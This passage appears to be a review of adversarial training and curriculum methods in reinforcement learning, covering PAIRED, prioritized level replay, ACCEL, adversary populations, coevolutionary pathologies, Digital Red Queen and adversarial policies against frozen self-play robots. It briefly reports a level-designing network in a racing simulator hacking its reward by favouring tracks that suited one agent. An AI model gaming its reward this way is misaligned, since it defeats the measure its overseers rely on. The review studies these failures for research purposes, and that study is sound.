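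Maximizing the average can go wrong too. Suppose one policy scores 75 on each of five levels, and five riskier policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the other, with each failing on a different level. Every risky policy averages 80 and beats the safe policy, but its regret on the level it fails is 100, while the safe policy's regret is never more than 25. This comparison assumes that each policy has a definite outcome on each level. An agent that picks one of the five risky policies at random averages 80 on every level, so its worst regret in expected return is only 20, but it still fails one time in five.

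### Transfer tests and a fairer baseline

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents, with no further training, on mazes designed by a person. Each method had five training runs and ten trials per run. On a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with a plain minimax adversary and 0% for agents trained with domain randomization. On a harder maze, called Maze, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 18% of trials (nine of 50), and agents trained with the other two methods never succeeded.

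A second test used a simulated hopper, with the adversary twisting the robot's joints. Over 300 training rounds, the adversary's maximum strength rose from a tenth of the robot's own to equal it. The plain minimax adversary then drove the hopper's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and hoppers trained against it coped better with altered mass and friction.

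The original maze comparison favored PAIRED. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the domain randomization baseline had only 25 blocks per maze, while PAIRED's designer could use up to 50. When they gave both methods 50, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization, which solved almost all the test mazes after about 500 million training steps. Random mazes with 50 blocks apparently have enough structure to teach navigation. Michael Dennis, PAIRED's lead author, is also joint first author of the later paper.

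### What goes wrong when regret is only an estimate

PAIRED underestimates regret when its antagonist is weak. If the antagonist also scores 0.3 on maze A, the estimate there is 0, the same as for the sealed maze B, even though a better agent could score 0.9 on A. The designer then gets no reward for building A, and the protagonist gets no practice on it.

Dennis and colleagues tried two variants of PAIRED to guard against an antagonist that had stopped improving. One used whichever of two agents was currently doing better as the antagonist, and the other used populations of agents and designers. Both transferred better than domain randomization and plain minimax but worse than the original PAIRED. They may have done worse than the original because a designer can't coordinate with an antagonist that keeps changing.

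The estimate can also be too high, because PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. Imagine a level that pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a coin. Every policy averages 0.5, so true regret is zero. But if the antagonist gets four attempts, its best is 1 with probability 15/16, and the estimate averages

15/16 − 1/2 ≈ 0.44

A designer that could add coin tosses to its levels would earn a steady reward for doing so. The mazes contain no such chance events, and Dennis and colleagues found that using the best attempt in them made the estimate less noisy.

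In a car-racing simulator, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues trained a designer that drew tracks through up to 12 control points and was rewarded when the antagonist outperformed the protagonist. The designer found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better. Training on them made the protagonist drive badly even on simple tracks, and the tracks became simpler still. The designer was hacking its reward, which was meant to measure how much the protagonist could usefully learn.

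### Replaying the levels worth practising

A program can also choose training levels without a learned designer, by generating random levels and keeping the useful ones. *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) scores each level by the error in the agent's predictions of its own return, on the theory that larger errors mean there is more to learn. On Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, combining PLR with the previous leading method raised the return on unseen levels by more than 76% over standard baselines.

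PLR keeps a fixed number of high-scoring levels in a buffer. At each step it either tries a new random level or replays one from the buffer, with a fixed probability of each. The chance of replaying a given level is

P = (1 − τ)P_score + τP_stale

P_score depends on the level's rank. In the simplest version it is proportional to 1/rank, so with three levels in the buffer the probabilities would be 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. P_stale grows with the time since the level was last sampled, so that old scores get rechecked, and τ sets the balance between P_score and P_stale. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this rule.

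Jiang, Dennis and colleagues replaced the prediction errors with scores meant to approximate regret. Both scores use the agent's value network, which predicts the return from each state. Positive value loss averages the cases in which the agent did better than predicted and counts the others as zero. The other score, MaxMC, is the average over an episode of

R_max − V(s)

where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever had on the level and V(s) is the predicted return.

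Training on random levels weakens the robustness guarantee. If a share p of training comes from regret-maximizing replay and the rest from random levels, then at equilibrium the protagonist's worst regret exceeds the lowest possible by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of returns. For returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, that bound is 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. To avoid this, robust PLR scores the random levels but never trains on them. It learns from less data, but in theory it reaches a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium. A variant, REPAIRED, puts levels from PAIRED's designer into the buffer instead of random ones.

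The table gives average returns on test mazes after 250 million steps. Each method had ten training runs, with 25 blocks per training maze.

| Test maze | Domain randomization | Plain minimax | PAIRED | REPAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Sixteen Rooms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
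| Mean of all eight | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

PAIRED trailed domain randomization on average even when both had a budget of 25 blocks. Robust PLR rose to 0.7 after 500 million steps, when it had made as many updates as plain PLR had at 250 million. In the racing simulator, Robust PLR beat plain PLR on copies of 20 Formula One tracks despite learning from half as much driving, and both replay methods beat domain randomization. REPAIRED improved on PAIRED there but did worse than domain randomization. In these two settings, searching through random levels worked better than training a network to design levels.

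### Evolving levels

Replay can only reuse levels that random sampling has already found, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out in a study of agents that learn the wrong goal from their training levels. If useful levels are rare, it helps to build new ones from the good ones found so far.

Wang, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, did this with obstacle courses for a two-legged walker. POET keeps a population of courses, each with its own agent. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes its cycle. Periodically, the courses whose agents score above a minimum become eligible to reproduce, and POET makes randomly altered copies of some of them. Each agent trains on its own course. POET then tests agents on each other's courses, and if an agent from another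 course does better than the course's own agent, a copy of the better agent replaces it.

Transfers between courses let an agent start on one obstacle with skills learned on another. Wang, Lehman and their co-authors report that POET solved many courses that neither direct training nor a curriculum leading straight towards the course could solve. But the agents are specialists, and POET relies on limits set by hand, such as filtering out walker courses on which the return falls outside 50 to 300.

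*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) replaces those limits with estimated regret. Its method, ACCEL, makes small random edits to levels the agent has just replayed, such as adding or removing a few blocks. It scores each edited level without training on it and keeps it if the score is high. This works only if similar levels have similar regret. ACCEL trains a single agent for all levels, and in the mazes it starts from empty rooms.

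On test mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, far larger than those in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for robust PLR's. Agents trained with domain randomization, PAIRED or plain minimax failed. On the walker, ACCEL averaged close to 75% of the best possible score over five tests, almost three times robust PLR's result. Many random courses are too hard to learn from, and the other agents may have learned to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling.

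The hardest walker test combined high stumps, wide pits and very rough ground. ACCEL solved 12% of these courses, ALP-GMM, another curriculum method, 2%, and PLR 1%. On courses with only pits, ACCEL solved 61% and ALP-GMM 58%. The walker comparisons used the same number of agent updates for each method but did not equalize the amount of simulation. In the mazes, ACCEL, robust PLR and domain randomization had 20,000 updates each, while PAIRED and plain minimax failed even with about 30,000.

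ACCEL also used far fewer simulation steps than POET. Parker-Holder and colleagues put the figure at under 0.05% of POET's total in one place and under 0.5% in another. They recreated the settings of six very hard courses that POET's specialists had solved. Nine of ten ACCEL agents solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts, but success rates were low. A generalist probably gives up some peak ability, but the comparison is imperfect because POET's agents faced one fixed course for each setting, while ACCEL's faced many.

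### Do the scores measure regret?

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built JaxNav, a simulator in which wheeled robots steer around obstacles using laser range readings. They first found that, with four robots at once, the leading regret-based methods failed to beat domain randomization.

To find out why, they examined the levels these methods selected with a single robot. The median level in PLR's buffer under MaxMC was one the agent already solved 98% of the time, and in ACCEL's buffer the figure was 100%. Training on such levels teaches the agent very little. Across 2,500 levels spread evenly from never solved to always solved, MaxMC correlated slightly with success rate and not at all with how much the agent could still learn. Positive value loss did only a little better.

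Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network makes the scores unreliable. When a robot sees little of the map, the network predicts its return badly, and a high score can come from either a bad prediction or bad driving. If the robot always earns 0.9 on a level but the network predicts 0.6, MaxMC gives a score of 0.3, even when no policy could do better.

They also tested regret without the estimation problem. With one robot, they scored each level by its failure rate, 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and sampled only solvable levels. On solvable levels, this score is close to true regret, and it did very well. When they allowed unsolvable levels back in, it performed poorly because levels that nobody could solve, like maze B, then scored highest.

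Their own method, Sampling For Learnability, drops regret and scores levels by

p(1 − p)

The score is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, about 0.02 for one it solves 98% of the time, and 0 for one it never solves. The program regularly tests the current agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest scores, and trains the agent on them. In some settings, it also trains the agent on new random levels.

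To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues tested each finished agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on the ones where it did worst. On these worst levels, their method beat domain randomization and PLR in single-robot JaxNav, in mazes and in a set of rule-based puzzles, and it beat ACCEL in the two settings where ACCEL applied. It also did best with four robots.

The differences were smaller elsewhere. With one robot, all methods had a similar average success rate over the whole set of levels. Most methods also did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, and domain randomization did about as well as every other method in mazes with few walls. Average results alone would have given little reason to prefer any curriculum over random levels.

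When Rutherford and colleagues compared their own method with its competitors, they tuned the basic learning settings for domain randomization and reused them for every method. In JaxNav, though, they used more tuning runs for PLR (90) and ACCEL (270) than for their own method (60). The learnability score works only where each attempt clearly succeeds or fails and the environment has no randomness.

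More recent work tries to improve or supplement regret estimates. *TRACED* (2025) describes CENIE, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar levels, and ADD, which uses estimated regret to steer a diffusion model (the type of network behind many image generators) as it produces levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) likewise argues that existing estimates are inadequate and proposes a new one, Maximised Negative Advantage. It reports that this estimate consistently improves every environment-design method tested. It also finds that replay methods fail in larger environments, because random generation seldom produces a level worth keeping. It therefore returns to the learned designer, which random search had beaten in the smaller mazes of 2021.

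## Populations of opponents and competitive evolution

A protagonist that trains against one adversary can learn to counter that adversary's behavior and little else. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always makes the same choice in the same state, the robot learns where the wind will come from and leans against it. It may then fall over when the wind stops because it is still leaning.

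A simple penalty function shows the size of the problem. Let the wind w be 1 from the north and −1 from the south, let k be how far the robot leans north, and let the penalty be (w − k)². A robot that trains in a steady north wind learns k = 1, which gives a penalty of 0 in that wind, 1 in still air and 4 in a south wind. If the robot meets both winds equally often, its average penalty is 1 + k², so it learns to stay upright (k = 0) and its penalty is 1 in either wind. A single adversary can produce either wind, but the robot trains only against the one the adversary currently chooses.

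Adding noise to the adversary's policy doesn't solve this. Policies for robot control usually add Gaussian noise to a preferred action at each step. If the noise is small, the robot can still counter the preferred action. Larger noise makes the gusts cancel out over time, so the robot never experiences a steady wind. The robot needs an opponent that picks a wind direction at random and keeps it for the whole episode.

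Vinitsky and colleagues get this effect with RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations), which starts several adversary networks with different random parameters and draws one for each episode. The chosen adversary adds its own action, capped at a quarter of the robot's maximum, to the robot's action. The robot learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from the episodes it plays in. The reward has no term that encourages the adversaries to differ, but once the robot can counter one of them well, another can gain by pushing in a different direction.

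### The swap test

The return at the end of training measures only how well the protagonist does against the adversary it trained with. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore repeated the training with different random seeds and swapped the adversaries between runs. The new adversaries had the same powers as the originals, so a protagonist at equilibrium should still have earned at least its guaranteed return against them.

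Agents trained with one adversary scored well against that adversary but very badly against adversaries from every other run. Agents trained with three adversaries were generally robust to all of them.

This result may instead have arisen because the three adversaries shared a fixed amount of training, which could have left each one weaker. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this and point to their tests with altered physics, where the adversaries' strength plays no part. The table gives average returns over ten seeds. The researchers chose the learning settings using the tuning tests, which varied the torso's mass and the overall friction. The held-out tests combined high friction on some body parts with low friction on others.

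| Robot and tests | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, tuning | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, tuning | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, tuning | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
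| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population made a large difference on the hopper and a modest one on the half-cheetah. On the ant, the number of adversaries (one, three or five) barely mattered. A single adversary slightly lowered the hopper's score in the tuning tests, whereas Pinto and colleagues had found a clear benefit on the same kind of robot. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the results differ because Pinto and colleagues hand-picked the points for applying forces.

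Domain randomization had the advantage of training on the same ranges of mass and friction that the tuning tests used. It performed best on the hopper and ant but badly on the half-cheetah, where the policy ran well only at low friction. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 times the normal value, it became the most robust method on the half-cheetah too. So randomization can match or beat adversaries if someone picks a good range.

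More adversaries didn't always help. On the hopper, the held-out return rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped at eleven, when their machines ran out of memory. They had fixed the total amount of experience, so each of eleven adversaries got about 9% of the episodes, and the robot may have learned to exploit undertrained opponents, though they did not confirm this. They also don't know why populations help. A population may approximate the random mixture of policies that an equilibrium can require, or it may just raise the chance that at least one adversary is strong. They suggest giving a single adversary a random signal as an extra input, so that it could choose randomly, for example between north and south, at the start of an episode. If it then did as well as a population, the mixture would be the better explanation.

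### Why two learners can circle an equilibrium

Two learners can also miss an equilibrium because each one keeps adjusting to the other. The smallest example has one number per side. The protagonist chooses x, the adversary chooses y, and the protagonist's payoff is

f(x, y) = xy

The equilibrium is x = y = 0, since neither side can change the payoff while the other stays at 0. Suppose both sides take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same time, the protagonist uphill and the adversary downhill:

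x′ = x + 0.1y

y′ = y − 0.1x

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²)

Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01. From (1, 0) the pair moves to (1, −0.1), then to (0.99, −0.2), and continues around the equilibrium in a widening spiral. After 100 steps the squared distance is 2.7 times its starting value. Smaller steps only slow the growth. With a step of 0.01 the factor is 1.0001, so longer training still moves the pair further from the equilibrium.

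If the two sides take turns instead, each responding to the other's newest value, they stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium and never converge. However, their average position over many steps approaches (0, 0). Fictitious play, the remedy for cycling that George W. Brown published in 1951, similarly relies on averages.

### Training against past opponents

The easiest way to use earlier opponents is to save copies of them and keep training against them. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that still has to beat rock while it learns to beat paper is less likely to cycle through the same strategies.

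Fictitious self-play applies this to learned policies. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) describes it as training approximate best responses to the average of the opponents' past policies. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played rock once and then paper once. A learner that looks only at the latest move would switch to scissors. Against the average of the two, paper earns 0.5 per game, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the learner chooses paper. Scissors becomes the best response only after the opponent has played paper three times. As the history grows, each new policy changes the average less, so the swings slow down and the average approaches a third for each move.

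Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, keep past policies separate and calculate how often to use each one:

1. Every policy in the collection plays every other, and the program records the results in a table.
2. The program treats the table as a small game and finds its equilibrium, which gives a probability for choosing each saved policy.
3. A new policy trains against opponents drawn with those probabilities, to approximate a best response. This training procedure is the "oracle".
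4. The new policy joins the collection, and the cycle repeats.

If the collection starts with only rock, the first new policy is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the two-policy table puts all its weight on paper, and the next response is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time. No response can gain against that mixture, so the search ends. In a large game, the responses are only approximate and the collection has to be much bigger. Ten policies make 45 pairings and 100 make 4,950, and each pairing may need many games to evaluate.

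*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) compared these methods on versions of rock-paper-scissors with 3, 100 and 1,000 moves. It measured distance from equilibrium by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. Fictitious play ended at 0.00002 with three moves, but at 4.6 with 100 and 6.0 with 1,000. PSRO ended at 0.0007, 0.012 and 0.001 respectively on the same three games. Fictitious play's guarantee applies only in the long run, which may be very long when there are many moves. Shi and colleagues had an interest in favoring a method they proposed in the same paper, but PSRO finished about ten times closer to equilibrium than that method with 1,000 moves.

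### Exploiters in the AlphaStar league

A saved opponent can only expose weaknesses that it already exploits. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) added agents to find new weaknesses. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players build an economy and an army, and many units counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors. Their system, AlphaStar, first learned by imitating human games and then trained in a league of agents.

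KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes which agents trained against each other. The main agents played themselves and all past players. Main exploiters played only the main agents, while league exploiters played all past players. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league, so the main agents kept training against exploiters that had found their weaknesses. The program could then reset an exploiter to the policy learned from human games, which probably helped it find different weaknesses because it did not have to start from its last successful strategy.

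An exploiter succeeds if it finds one odd attack that beats the main agent every time, even if ordinary players would easily stop that attack. The league's exploiters searched for weaknesses throughout training, whereas the swapped adversaries in Vinitsky and colleagues' test exposed them by accident.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. The ranking is based on average results against people, so it can't show how AlphaStar would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Garisto (2019) reported that Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen.

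### What a larger population costs the attacker

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested victims trained with populations of opponents. They froze each victim after training, trained new adversaries against it and counted how many steps the adversaries needed to outperform it. This is more demanding than a swap test because the attacker can adapt to the particular victim.

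They alternated between updating the protagonist against all the opponents and updating the opponents against the protagonist. The opponents differed only in their random starting parameters. Unlike Vinitsky and colleagues, they trained each opponent for as many steps as the protagonist, so training with n opponents took n + 1 times the protagonist's steps in total. They used two small zero-sum games, trained five victims for each setting and attacked each victim with three adversaries.

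The first game was Laser Tag, in which two agents move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. Victims trained for 25 million steps, and attackers needed fewer than 15 million on average to beat those trained by self-play, though some of these victims were much harder to beat than others. Czempin and Gleave then trained victims against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents, and attackers generally needed more steps as the population grew. With 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as many steps as against self-play victims, but adding opponents helped less as the population got larger.

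Training 80 opponents for 25 million steps each takes 2 billion steps, and this defence forced the attacker to train for only about 15 million more. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against the self-play victims, the attackers' average result got worse after about 20 million steps, so the self-play victims looked more robust by the end of the attack. Czempin and Gleave think that attack training was less stable against self-play victims. If so, the decline reflects a problem with the attack and is weak evidence about the strength of the defence.

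In the second game, Simple Push, an aggressor tries to reach a target, but only the defender can tell it from a decoy. The standard attack failed to exploit agents trained by self-play in the original game. Czempin and Gleave therefore let the agents send each other any of 50 meaningless tokens. Attacks then succeeded, even though a perfect player would ignore the tokens. An attacker playing as the defender got almost twice the ordinary defender's return against the same self-play aggressor.

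Training against two opponents prevented most of this. The attacker then needed at least 25 million steps, as many as the victim had trained for, to gain an advantage, and that advantage stayed small even after 50 million. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 did no better than two. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, which would explain why Laser Tag needed more. They think the extra computation is often acceptable, since a defender may have more computing power than the attacker or may be able to limit how often the attacker can query the policy. The defence is therefore more useful for a system behind a restricted interface than for one whose weights anyone can download.

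### Hosts and parasites

Researchers in evolutionary computing had used populations of adversaries much earlier. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, wanted to evolve small sorting networks. A sorting network orders a list through a fixed sequence of comparisons, swapping the two compared items if they are in the wrong order. A good network sorts every list with as few comparisons as possible.

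With random test lists, evolution soon produced sorting networks that sorted most of them, and the scores no longer separated good networks from better ones. For example, a network that fails on one list in a thousand will get the same score as a perfect network on about 90% of tests that use 100 random lists.

Hillis evolved the test lists as a second population. The fitness of the networks, the hosts, depended on how many lists they sorted, and the fitness of the lists, the parasites, depended on how many networks failed to sort them. When the hosts learned to sort one kind of list, parasites of that kind lost fitness and others spread. Hillis reported that the parasites kept the search from getting stuck on networks that were better than their close variants but far from the best possible. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, criticizes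 Hillis's paper for not measuring its results properly, so the paper is better evidence for the idea than for the size of the benefit.

The number of contests is a practical limit. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) compares ways of pairing individuals. If two populations have 80 members each and every member meets every member of the other population, there are 6,400 contests per generation. Giving each individual one opponent takes only 80 contests, but an individual's score then depends heavily on which opponent it happened to meet.

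In the mid-1990s, Rosin and Belew introduced three techniques for getting more out of these contests, which Casas describes. They tested them on the game Nim and on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe:

- With competitive fitness sharing, all the hosts that beat a parasite split the reward for it. If ten hosts beat the same parasite, each gets a tenth of a point, while the only host to beat another parasite gets a whole point. A host with a rare skill can survive this way even if it loses most of its contests.
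- Shared sampling reduces the number of contests by testing against a small sample of opponents. It starts with the individual that won most often in the previous generation and adds others that can beat the opponents it lost to.
- The hall of fame stores the best individual from each generation. Later generations have to compete against these old champions as well as against their contemporaries.

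The hall of fame resembles a league of frozen players, but as the archive grows, current opponents account for less and less of an individual's score. Nolfi and Floreano tried it in 1998 on robots that chased or fled from each other. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, report that those robots got better at beating the archived opponents but ended up less effective than robots evolved without an archive. They attribute this to the robots overfitting to the few distinct kinds of opponent in the archive.

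### Four ways coevolution goes wrong

Researchers call the recurring failures of competitive coevolution "pathologies". *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) describes them, as do O'Reilly and colleagues.

| Pathology | Sign | Usual remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Old strategies keep returning, and scores rise and fall with no lasting gain | An archive of past opponents |
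| Disengagement | One side wins every contest, so all its members get the same score | Less reward for unbeatable individuals; help for the weaker side |
| Overspecialization | Individuals beat some opponents and neglect the rest | Varied opponents, kept apart in neighbourhoods or separate populations; fitness sharing |
| Forgetting | Later individuals lose to opponents that their ancestors could beat | An archive of past opponents |

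Cycling can also occur in games less symmetrical than rock-paper-scissors. Simione and Nolfi describe a cycle of four strategies in which each change is an improvement against the current opponent. Predators alternate between A and D, and prey between B and C. A beats B, so the prey switch to C, which beats A. The predators then switch to D, which beats C. If B beats D, the prey return to B, the predators return to A, and the cycle repeats.

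Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge demonstrate disengagement with a simple game between two populations, hosts and parasites. Each individual is a string of 100 bits, and the string with more ones wins. When random mutation is equally likely to write a one or a zero, competition drives both populations from all zeros to all ones. The researchers then made 75% of the parasites' mutations write a one, but only 25% of the hosts'. Once the parasites were far enough ahead to win every contest, all hosts scored 0 and all parasites scored 1. Selection could no longer favour better hosts over worse ones, so both populations drifted under mutation alone, which tends towards 25 ones for the hosts and 75 for the parasites. The same thing happens to a maze agent when its adversary builds only impossible mazes.

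One remedy, called reduced virulence, pays the stronger side less for winning too often. If x is the share of contests that a parasite wins, its fitness is

2x/v − x²/v²

where v lies between 0.5 and 1. At v = 1, more wins always mean more fitness. At v = 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x), which is four times the learnability score that Rutherford and colleagues use to pick training levels. A parasite that beats half the hosts then has the highest fitness, and one that beats them all has none. For values in between, the ideal win rate is v itself.

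The designer has to choose v without knowing how uneven the contest will be, so a later method adjusts v during the run. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's alternative replaces individuals when the gap between the two populations' average scores widens. It copies the best individuals over the worst in the weaker population, and the worst over the best in the stronger one. In the bit-string game, this method found good solutions about as well as adjusting v automatically did, and it was better at keeping the populations engaged.

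Shi and colleagues' 2025 method combines an archive's stability with pressure from current opponents, without needing an ever-growing archive. Each population keeps one past individual as a "marker". An individual's fitness is a weighted sum of its results against the opposing population's marker and against that population's current members. The method replaces markers only under conservative rules.

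### Testing whether evolution makes progress

Scores against current opponents can't show whether either side is getting better overall. Simione and Nolfi therefore distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress against past ones, and global progress against all possible opponents, including ones the population has never met. The hall of fame selects directly for historical progress, but robustness requires global progress.

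Researchers evolved simulated wheeled robots as predators and prey in a square arena, 3 metres on a side. Predators had to touch the prey as quickly as possible, and prey had to avoid being caught for as long as possible. Each population had 80 members. In each phase of the algorithm, 10 members of one population evolved for 100 generations against 10 opponents chosen to be strong and to differ in which strategies beat them. The program then tested the 80 original robots and the 10 evolved ones against all 80 opponents and kept the best 80. This test was likely to eliminate a robot that had improved against its 10 training opponents but got worse against the other 70. Machine learning researchers similarly use held-out data to detect overfitting.

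Simione and Nolfi ran this algorithm five times for 150,000 generations. On a fitness scale from 0 to 1, the final predators scored about 0.25 against contemporary prey and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey scored about 0.75 against contemporary predators and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. To measure global progress, Simione and Nolfi tested earlier robots against opponents from generation 150,000, which they had never met. By this measure, predators improved significantly on their ancestors until generation 80,000, and prey until generation 120,000. These end points are rough because they come from many statistical tests on only five runs.

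A plain coevolutionary algorithm showed no historical or global progress in the same number of generations. Its robots faced all 80 opponents in every generation, compared with 10 for the successful new algorithm, so the number of opponents was not the main factor. The plain algorithm had no held-out opponents to filter out robots that had adapted only to the ones they trained with. A simplified version of the new algorithm, with the filter but a less careful choice of opponents, also made long-term progress, though its final robots were weaker.

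Simione and Nolfi point out that success against a limited set of held-out opponents doesn't guarantee success against all opponents. In these experiments the held-out robots also came from the same evolving population, so they could all have shared the same weakness.

### Language models that evolve programs

Kumar and colleagues used a language model instead of random mutation to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 programming game in which short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. A warrior can overwrite any instruction, including its own, and wins by making its opponents crash while it keeps running. A small change to its code can completely change the outcome of a battle, and most random changes break the program. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the first warriors and then revised them, and results in simulated battles determined which versions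 survived. The language model did not learn from these results.

The fitness measure rewards warriors for surviving and for eliminating opponents. In a battle between two warriors, two points are spread evenly over the battle, and the warriors still running at each moment split that moment's points equally. If one warrior crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5.

In their first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. Almost all of the human warriors (96.3%) lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average, so evolution against one fixed opponent had produced specialists.

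Their main method, Digital Red Queen, evolves a new warrior each round to do well in battles that include champions from earlier rounds. The winner then joins those champions. Within a round, the program groups candidates by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each group. Without this grouping, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

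They ran this 96 times from different human-written starting points and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors, without evolving against that test set. On average, champions beat or tied with a larger share of the test set as the rounds went on. One warrior they highlight beat 80% of the test set and tied with another 4%. Training against more previous champions also reduced cycling. They found 77% fewer trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A when each round included up to ten previous champions than when it included only the latest.

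Champions from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they beat, though their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a tendency towards one general-purpose way of fighting. The tendency is weak and appears only in statistics over many runs. According to their fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

These warriors became more general, but Kumar and colleagues measured their generality only against human-written programs. They did not freeze a final champion and evolve new warriors solely to beat it, as Czempin and Gleave did with their victims. Their first experiment suggests such an attack could work, since evolving programs against individual human warriors produced programs that together beat 89% of those warriors outright.

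## Trained adversaries against self-play agents in robotics and Go

Czempin and Gleave tested each victim by freezing it and training new adversaries solely to beat it. Researchers have used the same test on simulated robots and on a Go program stronger than any person.

Freezing the victim favours the attacker, since the victim can't adapt. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) consider a frozen victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. The attacker's access to the victim also matters. With black-box access, the attacker can only watch how the victim acts. Grey-box access also lets the attacker run the victim's network on any input, and white-box access reveals the network's parameters.

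### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues used black-box access to attack simulated robots from an earlier project. The robots had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of its victim's total, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing, with no other guidance.

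In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner's ordinary opponent won 47% of games as the blocker, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

The runner normally observes the positions of its opponent's joints, so Gleave and colleagues tested it with those readings replaced by a fixed, typical starting position. The ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but the runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by manipulating what the runner saw, using only the movements of its own body.

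The adversary doesn't win only because its behavior is strange. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling. But they won 30% to 50% of games in a penalty shoot-out, so in that game the victims coped badly with almost anything unfamiliar.

The attack was also weaker in some games. A humanoid sumo wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary couldn't lie down and instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. Adversaries did even worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what it observes. A victim observes 24 joint-position values for a humanoid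 opponent and 15 for a four-legged one. The weaker results in four-legged sumo support this explanation, but four-legged robots are also harder to topple.

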